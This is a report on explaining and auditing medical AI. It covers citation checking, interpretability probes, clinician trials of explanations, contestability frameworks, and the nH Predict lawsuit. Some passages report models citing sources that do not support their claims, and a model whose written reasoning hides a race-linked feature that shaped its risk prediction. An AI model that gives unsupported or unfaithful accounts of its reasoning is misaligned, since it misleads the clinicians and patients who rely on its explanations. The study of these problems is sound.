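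### Checking claims against their sources

Nobody can confirm from the text alone that a reason determined an answer, but anyone with the source can check whether the reason is true. The auditor splits the answer into single claims and checks each one in four steps:

1. Does the cited document or record entry exist, and does it belong to this patient?
2. Does the cited passage appear in it?
3. Does the passage support the whole claim, including any number, date or negation?
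4. Does anything else in the record or the current guidelines contradict the claim?

A computer can do the second step by looking for an exact match, but this doesn't check the context. For example, a model could quote "chest pain" exactly from "patient denies chest pain" and still report the opposite of what the doctor wrote. The auditor should read at least the full sentence and check its date. The fourth step matters because a search can miss documents or find old ones. Sugihara and colleagues warn that a model that relies on retrieved documents can repeat errors from an outdated database.

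In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

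An unsupported statement can still be true, so these are not rates of medical error. GPT-4o is several generations old, and questions from the public differ from questions about a patient's record, so a hospital should measure how often its own system makes unsupported claims. If a clinician checks 100 claims and finds 30 without support, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 39%, which is precise enough to show that staff cannot rely on the references without reading them. The clinician should count separately the references that do not exist, the cited passages that do not support the claim, and the claims with no reference, because each problem has a different remedy.

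Links to sources help only if readers open them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI Overviews click through to a source. Experiments with clinicians could test whether doctors open the links in written reasons more often.

A supported claim can also be irrelevant to how the model reached its answer. Afolabi and colleagues required exact quotations, yet removing a quoted passage usually left the answer unchanged. Accurate citations do not make the explanation faithful, but they give a doctor evidence for or against the diagnosis, which she needs to refute it.

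### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers a model calculates between its input and its output. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the patient's sex, from these values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the values and checking whether the output changes, much as they would mask part of an input.

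In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests and asked which other symptom to ask about. The question did not name pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but internal features that the researchers associated with it became active. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested a different symptom. This is stronger evidence that the model used the diagnosis as an intermediate step than a written explanation would be. But the researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

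In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into features that people can try to name. In Google's open Gemma 2 models, they found a feature linked to Black patients that also responded to words such as "incarceration". When they increased the feature's activity, the model predicted a higher risk that a patient would become belligerent, but its chain of thought did not mention race as a factor. A medical auditor who read only the written reasons would have missed the effect of race.

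Using the same method to reduce the bias worked in simple settings but was less successful in realistic clinical tasks. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which hospitals do not get with most commercial products, and someone has to decide what each feature means. For example, a feature that responds to "African American" and "incarceration" could represent race, a stereotype or a mixture of both.

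An auditor can test a single disputed answer more simply, without access to the model's internals. She changes the patient's stated race, runs both versions several times and compares the answers. If they differ consistently, she has evidence that race affected the output, whatever reasons the model gave.

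## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs

A faithful explanation may not affect a clinician's decision, and an unfaithful one may persuade her to follow a wrong output. Researchers test this by showing clinicians a model's outputs, including some deliberately chosen wrong ones, with and without explanations, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject. The larger experiments show little sign that explanations help people reject wrong outputs, although explanations sometimes lead people to follow right ones more often. Most of the medical experiments are too small to settle the question.

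### Why average accuracy misleads

Following a wrong output is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. An experiment has to count them separately, because average accuracy mixes the two. In a task with only two possible answers:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of outputs that are right, f is the share of right outputs that people follow, and r is the share of wrong outputs that they reject.

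*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates unusually clearly, though its 240 participants were people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, not clinicians. They judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with written reasons for all three.

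| | Overall verdict only | Split verdicts with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Average accuracy rose by 5 points even though people rejected fewer wrong outputs, because three quarters of the outputs were right. Someone who followed every output would have scored 75%, better than either group.

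The study's four groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong outputs, so the fall in rejections could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues then pooled the groups to measure the effect of each addition separately. Splitting the verdict significantly reduced the rejection of wrong outputs, from 41.9% to 35.8%. The drop from 40.0% to 37.7% when reasons were added was not significant.

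An experiment also needs enough wrong outputs. Suppose clinicians reject 40% of wrong outputs without explanations and 50% with them. Researchers need about 385 judgments of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They need more if each clinician makes several of the judgments, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. Mishra and colleagues had about 240 judgments of wrong outputs in each of their four groups, and most medical studies have far fewer.

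Some studies include no wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, so its gain in accuracy doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that average accuracy was the most common main measure in diagnostic studies. An auditor who reads that a product's explanations "improve accuracy" should ask the provider for clinicians' accuracy when the output was correct and, separately, when it was wrong.

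### The trials of 2023 and 2024

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the errors of a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states; 226 saw explanations and 231 did not. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from versions of the model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were images showing what the model had responded to.

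Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the normal model and its explanations than without AI, and 11.3 points less accurate with the biased model. Explanations did not prevent this drop. Clinicians who saw them were 2.3 points more accurate on the biased predictions than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to show clearly that wrong outputs mislead clinicians, but not to rule out that explanations prevent a small part of the harm.

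*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, the participants were 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists. A *local* explanation pointed to an area of the X-ray, while a *global* one gave more general reasoning and showed similar images from earlier examinations.

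AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that when the advice was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations therefore helped physicians accept right advice, but with either kind, wrong advice led to a wrong diagnosis about three times in four. The 2.5-point gap is too small to show that global explanations help with errors, and the figures do not show how physicians would have done with the advice alone.

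Local explanations also shortened the time physicians spent considering the advice, which helps only when the advice is right. The physicians were not always aware that the type of explanation had affected them.

### Written reasons for radiologists and general practitioners

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words, as they would in practice. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from GPT-4, an older language model, in different formats.

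| What the radiologists saw | Model was right | Gain over no AI | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

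(The ranges cover cases in which the model's explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong.)

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. That holds when the reasons are compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong outputs about as often with the reasons as with the single diagnosis. The advantage over the single diagnosis seems to come mainly from the correct outputs, which radiologists followed more often when they could read the reasons.

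Even that advantage is uncertain. The model was right more often when it wrote out its reasons, which would have helped readers even if the reasons themselves did not. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, the group with step-by-step reasons still did better. But the group had no significant advantage when they analysed only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

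There were also very few wrong outputs: four with step-by-step reasons, five with the single diagnosis and seven with the list. Some of the cases differed between these formats, so one unusually tempting mistake could change the result. The researchers also counted an output as followed whenever the radiologist gave the same diagnosis, although she could have made the same mistake without the model. The experiment can show a difference as large as 30% versus 63%, but not a moderate one.

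Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, varied the format of an AI's explanations and how often the AI was wrong. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung lesions in 40 trials each, choosing from three options. The AI explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors were right in 97.5% of trials with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

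These doctors evidently caught most of the errors, but the task was too easy to show which format helped. The percentages correspond to about 11 wrong answers with the reliable AI and 20 with the unreliable one, spread over four formats. Every format included an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations were better than none. Doctors found the decision tree least demanding and trusted highlighted text most, but neither format made them more accurate.

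### Heat maps and feature scores

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested heat maps with medical geneticists diagnosing syndromes that affect the shape of the face. The 31 geneticists looked at 18 photographs of children and young people and decided which of five syndromes, if any, each person had. The model had misclassified six of the photographs. Each geneticist first gave a diagnosis, then saw the model's probabilities and could change the diagnosis. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw a heat map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

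When the model was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by 21.3 points without explanations and by 20.5 points with them. Their confidence fell more with explanations. A rough calculation from the published spread puts the margin of error on the 0.8-point difference in accuracy at about 18 points either way, so explanations might have prevented most of the loss in accuracy or nearly doubled it.

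Other studies of doctors suggest that heat maps and feature scores add little to the effect of the AI's output. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. These averages do not show how many wrong predictions the neurosurgeons rejected. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their prescriptions, but showing the features behind a suggestion did not increase its influence.

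How useful the intensive-care doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found a similar gap between preference and performance among 33 doctors and medical students. Participants preferred a box drawn on the X-ray together with a written report, which they rated 4.18 out of 5 for being easy to understand, but 32% of their diagnoses with this format were wrong and 20% were partly wrong. Heat maps led to the most wrong diagnoses, but each participant saw only one wrong output per format, which is too few to rank the formats reliably.

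A hospital cannot choose a display by asking its staff which one they like. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which is confidence in a system, from reliance, which is dependence on it because its outputs have proved correct. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust mainly asked people how they felt.

### Scrambled explanations for insulin doses

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when the explanation itself is wrong. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with the model's dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation of which factors had raised or lowered it. At least a week passed between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference dose.

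The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units in the first round, when they worked alone, 1.01 units in the second, with the model's dose, and 0.89 units in the third, with the explanation. The improvement from the second round to the third was not significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since the order was always the same. Their confidence rose with each round, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. Junior clinicians improved significantly, while senior ones hardly changed.

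In ten cases, the researchers secretly scrambled the explanation by assigning the factors' effects at random. The model then improved clinicians' decisions less and sometimes made them worse, especially among junior clinicians. Because scrambling changed only the explanation, the experiment did not test whether clinicians notice a wrong dose. A clinician who rejected a good dose because its explanation was nonsense had good reason to be suspicious but ended up with a worse dose.

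The published result cannot show whether this happened, because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. The study had only eight clinicians and ten cases, so it is best read as a warning that a bad explanation can reduce the benefit of good advice. An auditor who finds a faithful, accurate model with an unfaithful explanation method should therefore not assume the explanation is harmless.

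### Why the results conflict

Expertise explains some of the differences. In the insulin study, explanations helped junior clinicians more, and bad ones hurt them more. But Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience. The effect may depend on whether the clinician can check the particular case. An explanation that points to the corner of an eye, for example, is useful only to someone who can tell whether that corner looks abnormal. Sümer and colleagues found that, with or without explanations, the model's help improved geneticists' diagnoses of faces with obvious features but not of faces with subtle ones.

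This could also explain why step-by-step reasons did better than heat maps. A radiologist can check a statement like "The lesion has a calcified rim" against the scan, even if the statement had no part in producing the model's answer, but a red patch gives her no specific claim to check. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation.

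Whether an explanation helps also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the used-car study, the participants with split verdicts and reasons followed 9.6 percentage points more of the right outputs and 8.4 points more of the wrong ones. That raises average accuracy only if more than about 47% of outputs are right. Basar and colleagues found that 49% of their software's positive outputs for consolidation were correct, so the same shift among radiologists would barely raise accuracy. For sepsis alerts, of which perhaps 13% are right, it would lower accuracy by about 6 points. People would probably not react to sepsis alerts exactly as they did to car prices, but a display that did well in one experiment can still do harm where errors are more common.

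The researchers also chose the error rates in these experiments, from about a quarter of outputs in the used-car study to half in Wagner and Schlippe's. Clinicians who encounter an error every few cases may stay more alert than those who encounter one a week.

None of these experiments tested the effect of time pressure. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and their step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, three times the length of the plain answers. Each takes most of a minute to read, so a radiologist with a long queue may read only the diagnosis, as if no explanation had been given.

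### Recording one's own judgment first

A hospital can require clinicians to enter their own reading before they see the model's output. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that users often deferred to AI suggestions, including wrong ones, unless the interface prompted them to review the suggestions deliberately (cited in Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*).

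Kraft and colleagues tested the timing of a model's help with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. The scorers had to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain activity. The model's threshold was set low so that it would miss few arousals, leaving the scorers to remove the false ones. They used the model either from the start or to check their own finished work. In some conditions they saw only the model's marks, and in others they also saw explanations and the model's confidence.

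When scorers got the model's help after scoring rather than from the start, they were about 30% better at finding individual arousals if its output was explained than if it wasn't. Explanations and later help both made the work slower, and most scorers preferred the faster option of having help from the start.

The result is promising, but the study included eight people and did not count right and wrong outputs separately. The study also measured the improvement against the kind of labels the developers had used to train the model, so a scorer could have appeared more accurate simply by agreeing with the model more often.

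In Sümer and colleagues' study, all 31 geneticists committed to a diagnosis before they saw the model's, yet wrong outputs still lowered their accuracy by about 21 points. They might have done worse if they had seen the output first, but the study had no group that did.

The delay can also make correct outputs less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A hospital should therefore weigh the two kinds of mistake before deciding when to show the output. An early suggestion may be worth the risk for a screening tool meant to draw attention to things doctors overlook. In the case of the disputed pneumonia score of 0.81, the radiologist can read the film herself, so she loses little by reading it first without the score. Doing so also lets an auditor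 see whether the output changed her mind.

### Showing the case for and against

Another approach is to present arguments against the output as well as for it. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes an experiment in which medical students and clinicians choose between two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. In one version a single system presents both diagnoses, and in the other two systems each defend their own. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the plan. Every participant does five ordinary cases first, so any improvement in the later cases could partly come from practice.

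The evidence on simpler ways of showing disagreement is mixed. In the used-car study, showing participants when the model's verdict on the photographs contradicted its verdict on the specifications did not change their decisions. When the two verdicts agreed, participants followed the overall verdict more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make it more likely to be correct. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

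They also cite a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong. In another study, inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong outputs. A hospital would want the second result. Such inconsistencies may work better because the reader can see which statement is in doubt.

Ranked lists of diagnoses seem to be a poor substitute for an argument against the model's output. Although the lists named alternatives, the radiologists who saw them followed the model's first choice most of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. A display that presents evidence against the output could have the same effect unless it leaves open the possibility that both the model's diagnosis and the alternative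 are wrong.

### Displaying uncertainty

Chapagai and colleagues found that the model's confidence identified wrong outputs better than heat maps did, which is a good reason to show it to clinicians. But showing it is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Wrong outputs misled the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study even though they all saw the model's probabilities. The sleep scorers saw confidence and explanations together, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

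The review by Strong and colleagues included 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or interpretability, but 22 showed that the format mattered, because some styles increased mental effort or led people to infer more certainty than the AI's output warranted. These counts combine studies with very different tasks, so they do not measure how well such displays work.

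Radiologists can read the observed rate of disease as quickly as an uncalibrated score, but a hospital that shows the rate would still have to test whether it leads them to reject more wrong outputs.

### Testing a display on past cases

A hospital can run that test itself on past cases whose true diagnosis is known, including some where the output was wrong. Clinicians read each case with one of two displays, without knowing how many outputs are wrong, and the hospital calculates the two rates for each display. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the rejection of wrong outputs, 20 clinicians would each have to judge about 20 wrong outputs with each display. A small hospital can manage this only over several sessions or by sharing cases with other hospitals.

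Before a study tests whether clinicians catch wrong outputs, other doctors should confirm that those outputs are wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) used simulated patients with sepsis. Intensive-care doctors judged the planned advice before the experiment, and 93% of their ratings agreed with the intended label of safe or unsafe. Without this check, researchers could count a clinician as over-reliant for following a defensible output.

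The hospital should also record how long each case takes. If a display doubles the reading time and helps radiologists catch one more error in a hundred cases, the extra time might do more good if a second radiologist used it to read the doubtful films.

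## Building the case for reversing a decision

A clinician who catches a wrong output in time can usually overrule it. Once a hospital or an insurer has acted on the output, the patient or his doctor has to persuade someone else to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues analyse what evidence should be enough to justify a reversal by the decision maker's own standards.

### Three versions of the same decision

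The framework compares the decision actually made with two others. Each is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative):

1. The *actual* decision is d̂ = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ is the patient's data on record, p̂ is the model's score and τ is the threshold.
2. The decision that *the features warrant* is d = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x is the patient's true data, and p(x) is the real share of people with such data who have the disease.
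3. The decision that *fits the true state* is d* = y, where y is 1 if this patient has the disease and 0 if he does not.

The disputed X-ray scored 0.81, above the threshold of 0.50, so the actual decision is positive. Suppose that only 45% of patients with films like this one have pneumonia. The film then warrants a negative decision, because 45% is below the threshold. If this patient does have pneumonia, the hospital has reached the right result by luck.

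The threshold is part of the decision maker's own standards, because it reflects how many errors of each kind the hospital accepts. A patient who thinks 0.50 is too low is disputing the hospital's values, and the framework does not cover such disputes.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What the challenger can show | Evidence that can reach it |
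|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision does not fit the true state | Evidence the model did not have |
| Epistemic | The decision is not the one the features warrant | Wrong input values; conflicting outputs from equally good models |
| "Somewhere contestable" | The decision is wrong for some similar case | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with sound intuition |
| "Somewhere inaccurate" | The score is off for some similar case | LIME, combined with sound intuition |

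If the recorded data are correct, an error at the epistemic level implies an error at both levels below it. The top level follows this pattern less neatly. The lucky X-ray decision matched the true state, even though the features warranted a different decision.

### What explanations can prove

An explanation can conflict with a reasonable belief about a case. A counterfactual may show that a nearly identical patient would have received the opposite output. LIME may show that a feature lowers a score that it should raise. An *Anchor* is a rule stating which input values are enough to keep the model's output the same in nearly all similar cases, and it may contradict a doctor's own rule.

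Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts reveal an error somewhere near the case, but only if the person's intuition is right. If it is wrong, the conflict is not evidence about whether the decision was correct. They use an artificial model to show that the decision can be correct even when the intuition is right. In a medical version of their example, a blood marker between 0 and 1 equals the patient's true risk, and the threshold for a positive result is 0.5. A faulty model doubles the marker up to 0.5 and returns 2 − 2 × marker above that. It therefore gives a positive result between 0.25 and 0.75, when the correct range is everything above 0.5, so its decisions between 0.5 and 0.75 are correct.

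| Marker | Model's score | Output | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Negative, correct | A marker of 0.26 would have given a positive output |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Positive, correct | A higher marker lowers the score |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Positive, correct | Any marker between 0.25 and 0.75 gives a positive output |

All three explanations are faithful and each reveals a fault in the model, but the model's output was correct for each of these patients. In the first row, the model is wrong about the imaginary patient at 0.26, who should also be negative.

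The same thing can happen with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately overfitted model on German credit records. It rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. The pattern is indefensible, but it does not show that she would have repaid the loan. Most models make errors somewhere, so a nearby error is weak evidence about the case in dispute.

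### Whether a clinician's knowledge is enough

This argument does not apply when a clinician has a correct rule that covers the patient. In the third row, she might know that nobody with a marker below 0.5 needs treatment. Her rule does not cover the patient at 0.55, so she cannot use it to challenge his output. But if the model gave a positive output for a patient at 0.40, she could use her rule to show that the output was wrong, without needing the Anchor.

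Real medical rules of this kind have exceptions, but some are strong. If a patient has a lactate of 6 and his blood pressure stays low after fluids, a doctor can reject a "low risk" output whatever else the model took into account.

A counterfactual can also help prove that a decision is wrong if someone knows the right answer for the neighbouring case. Suppose two patients are so alike that they should receive the same decision, but the model treats them differently. If hospital records show that the model's output is right for one patient, it must be wrong for the other. This argument requires real patients close to the counterfactual and a good reason to think that the remaining difference does not matter.

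The argument therefore holds when a clinician combines explanations with general intuitions, but it doesn't extend to everything she knows. Explanations can still help her find the evidence, as the bank's counterfactual did for Aisha in Huang and Grote's mortgage example.

Freiesleben and colleagues also leave aside complaints of discrimination, which a counterfactual can support even if the output is accurate.

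### Wrong input values

The first kind of evidence that warrants reversal shows that the model used wrong data and that the correct data would have led to a different decision. A decision maker would find this evidence hard to reject, because rejecting it would mean doubting its own model.

The sepsis alert for the 70-year-old man with a heart rate of 110 has a threshold of 0.30. With a recorded lactate of 3.0, his risk was 0.38. If that result came from another patient's blood and his own lactate was 1.2, the same formula gives a risk of 0.17, and the alert should not have fired. If his own lactate was 2.6, the risk is 0.32, so the alert would have fired even with the correct value.

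The challenger therefore has to run the model again with the correct value. Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, would allow people a limited number of queries for this. The new output may also be wrong, so a doctor who still suspects sepsis should keep investigating despite a corrected score of 0.17.

### Ten equally accurate models

The second kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally well-supported models give different outputs for the same person. Suppose two models are each right about 900 of 1,000 test patients. If they are wrong about different patients, they disagree about 200. Developers often end up with one model instead of another because of choices with no medical significance, such as the random numbers used to start training.

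Suppose a provider trains ten equally accurate models in the same way, and they score the disputed X-ray as follows:

0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.53, 0.47, 0.44, 0.38, 0.29

At a threshold of 0.50, six are positive and four are negative. If the film warrants a positive decision, four of the ten models are wrong. If it warrants a negative one, six are wrong. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this patient. In general:

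P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min(share of positive models, share of negative models)

The hospital's model is the one that returned 0.81. A radiologist who saw only that score would think the model was confident, even though much of that confidence came from which model the provider happened to ship.

The provider can answer that its model is better than the other nine. If the provider has good evidence for this, the bound no longer applies. Otherwise, the number of models sampled matters most. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the share of negative outputs runs from about 10% to 70%. With 100 models and the same split, it runs from 30% to 50%.

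The models must also be a fair sample. A challenger who trains hundreds of models can probably find one that favours him, and a provider can choose ten that agree. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random from those that are plausible and perform well, without regard to the person's data. In practice only the provider can do this, because it has the training data.

Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right. If all ten give a positive output, the lower bound is zero, but they may all have learned the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks, for example, could all have learned to rely on the lettering on the X-ray films.

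A six-to-four split also does not show that the opposite decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues count it among the evidence that can warrant reversal, but in medicine it is better evidence for setting the output aside until someone has investigated further, which for the X-ray means doing a CT scan. The case for reversal is stronger when an insurer refuses cover, because otherwise the patient bears the consequences of a result that depended on which model the insurer happened to use.

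### Evidence the model did not have

The third kind of evidence is facts that were not in the model's inputs. For example, the model may have read the film correctly, but a CT scan shows an old scar and no consolidation. Yaojun's thalassaemia is another example. This evidence comes closest to showing that a decision does not fit the true state. Medicine has more of it than lending does because a doctor can often examine the patient again.

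Freiesleben and colleagues argue from the principle that decisions should rest on all available evidence. They offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true for a threshold of 0.50 but not for every threshold.

Suppose 50 of 200 patients have a disease and the threshold for a positive output is a risk of 30%. Without further evidence, every patient has a risk of 25% and receives a negative output, so 50 decisions are wrong. A new test divides them into 100 patients with a risk of 35% and 100 with a risk of 15%. The first group now receives positive outputs, 65 of which are wrong. The second group still receives negative outputs, which miss 15 cases, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 80.

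The new test is still worth having, because missed cases fall from 50 to 15. A hospital that sets its threshold at 0.30 treats a missed case as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, and by that weighting the errors now do less harm overall. The principle still holds, but an auditor should weigh errors by their seriousness, not just count them.

The patient usually has to show why the new fact matters, because the decision maker has no model that includes it. A doctor's letter saying that he lives alone, cannot yet climb stairs and has an upstairs bedroom is stronger than one saying that he "needs more care", because it gives the reviewer specific facts that the prediction may not reflect.

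### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In the United States, such disputes often concern insurance. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lets private companies provide its benefits through Medicare Advantage plans. The largest lawsuits over algorithm-guided refusals concern cover under these plans for *post-acute care*, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay.

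*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lead case. Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, employees had a strong reason not to act on evidence that a patient needed a longer stay.

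According to Georgetown Law, the plaintiffs sued for breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith. They allege that UnitedHealth used AI to refuse care and ignored the judgment of the patients' own clinicians. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

No court has yet decided whether that is true. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the trial judge held that federal law displaced several of the state-law claims but not the two based on the contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company broke that promise.

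The March 2026 order gives the plaintiffs much of what an auditor would want for a trace. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- the review of nH Predict by the company's internal AI Review Board, and the names of the board's members;
- policies for care in skilled nursing facilities since 2017, two years before the company began using the program;
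- pay, performance and discipline of the staff who recommend post-acute care;
- the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, as far as they concern post-acute care;
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims.

The company does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, data and rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the court did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. But someone who wanted to show that the program's prediction of Lokken's stay was wrong would need much of this material to check the inputs used for him and redo the calculation.

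The case is therefore mainly about who made the decisions, and only indirectly about whether they were right. The plaintiffs base their main damages calculation on the claim that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had been promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). On that theory, a member could have a claim without proving that the company should have paid for his care. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with regulators, and the plaintiffs object that it has raised this too late.

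*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set the trial for December 2027 at the earliest. The trial would therefore start more than five years after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's care, so a lawsuit cannot replace a quick appeal.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Another suit concerns PxDx, a Cigna system that allegedly let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one per second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs in a case over Cigna's automated refusals asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

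### What reversal rates show

In the complaint about nH Predict, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News reports often call the 90% figure the model's "error rate", but it covers only refusals that were appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The people who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, and many others with good cases may have been too ill to appeal.

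HEALTH CARE un-covered also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. The plans made nearly 50 million decisions on *prior authorisation*, the approval that an insurer requires before paying for a treatment, and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those they reconsidered. Insurers therefore reversed about a tenth of all refusals, and about 2.8 million went unchallenged.

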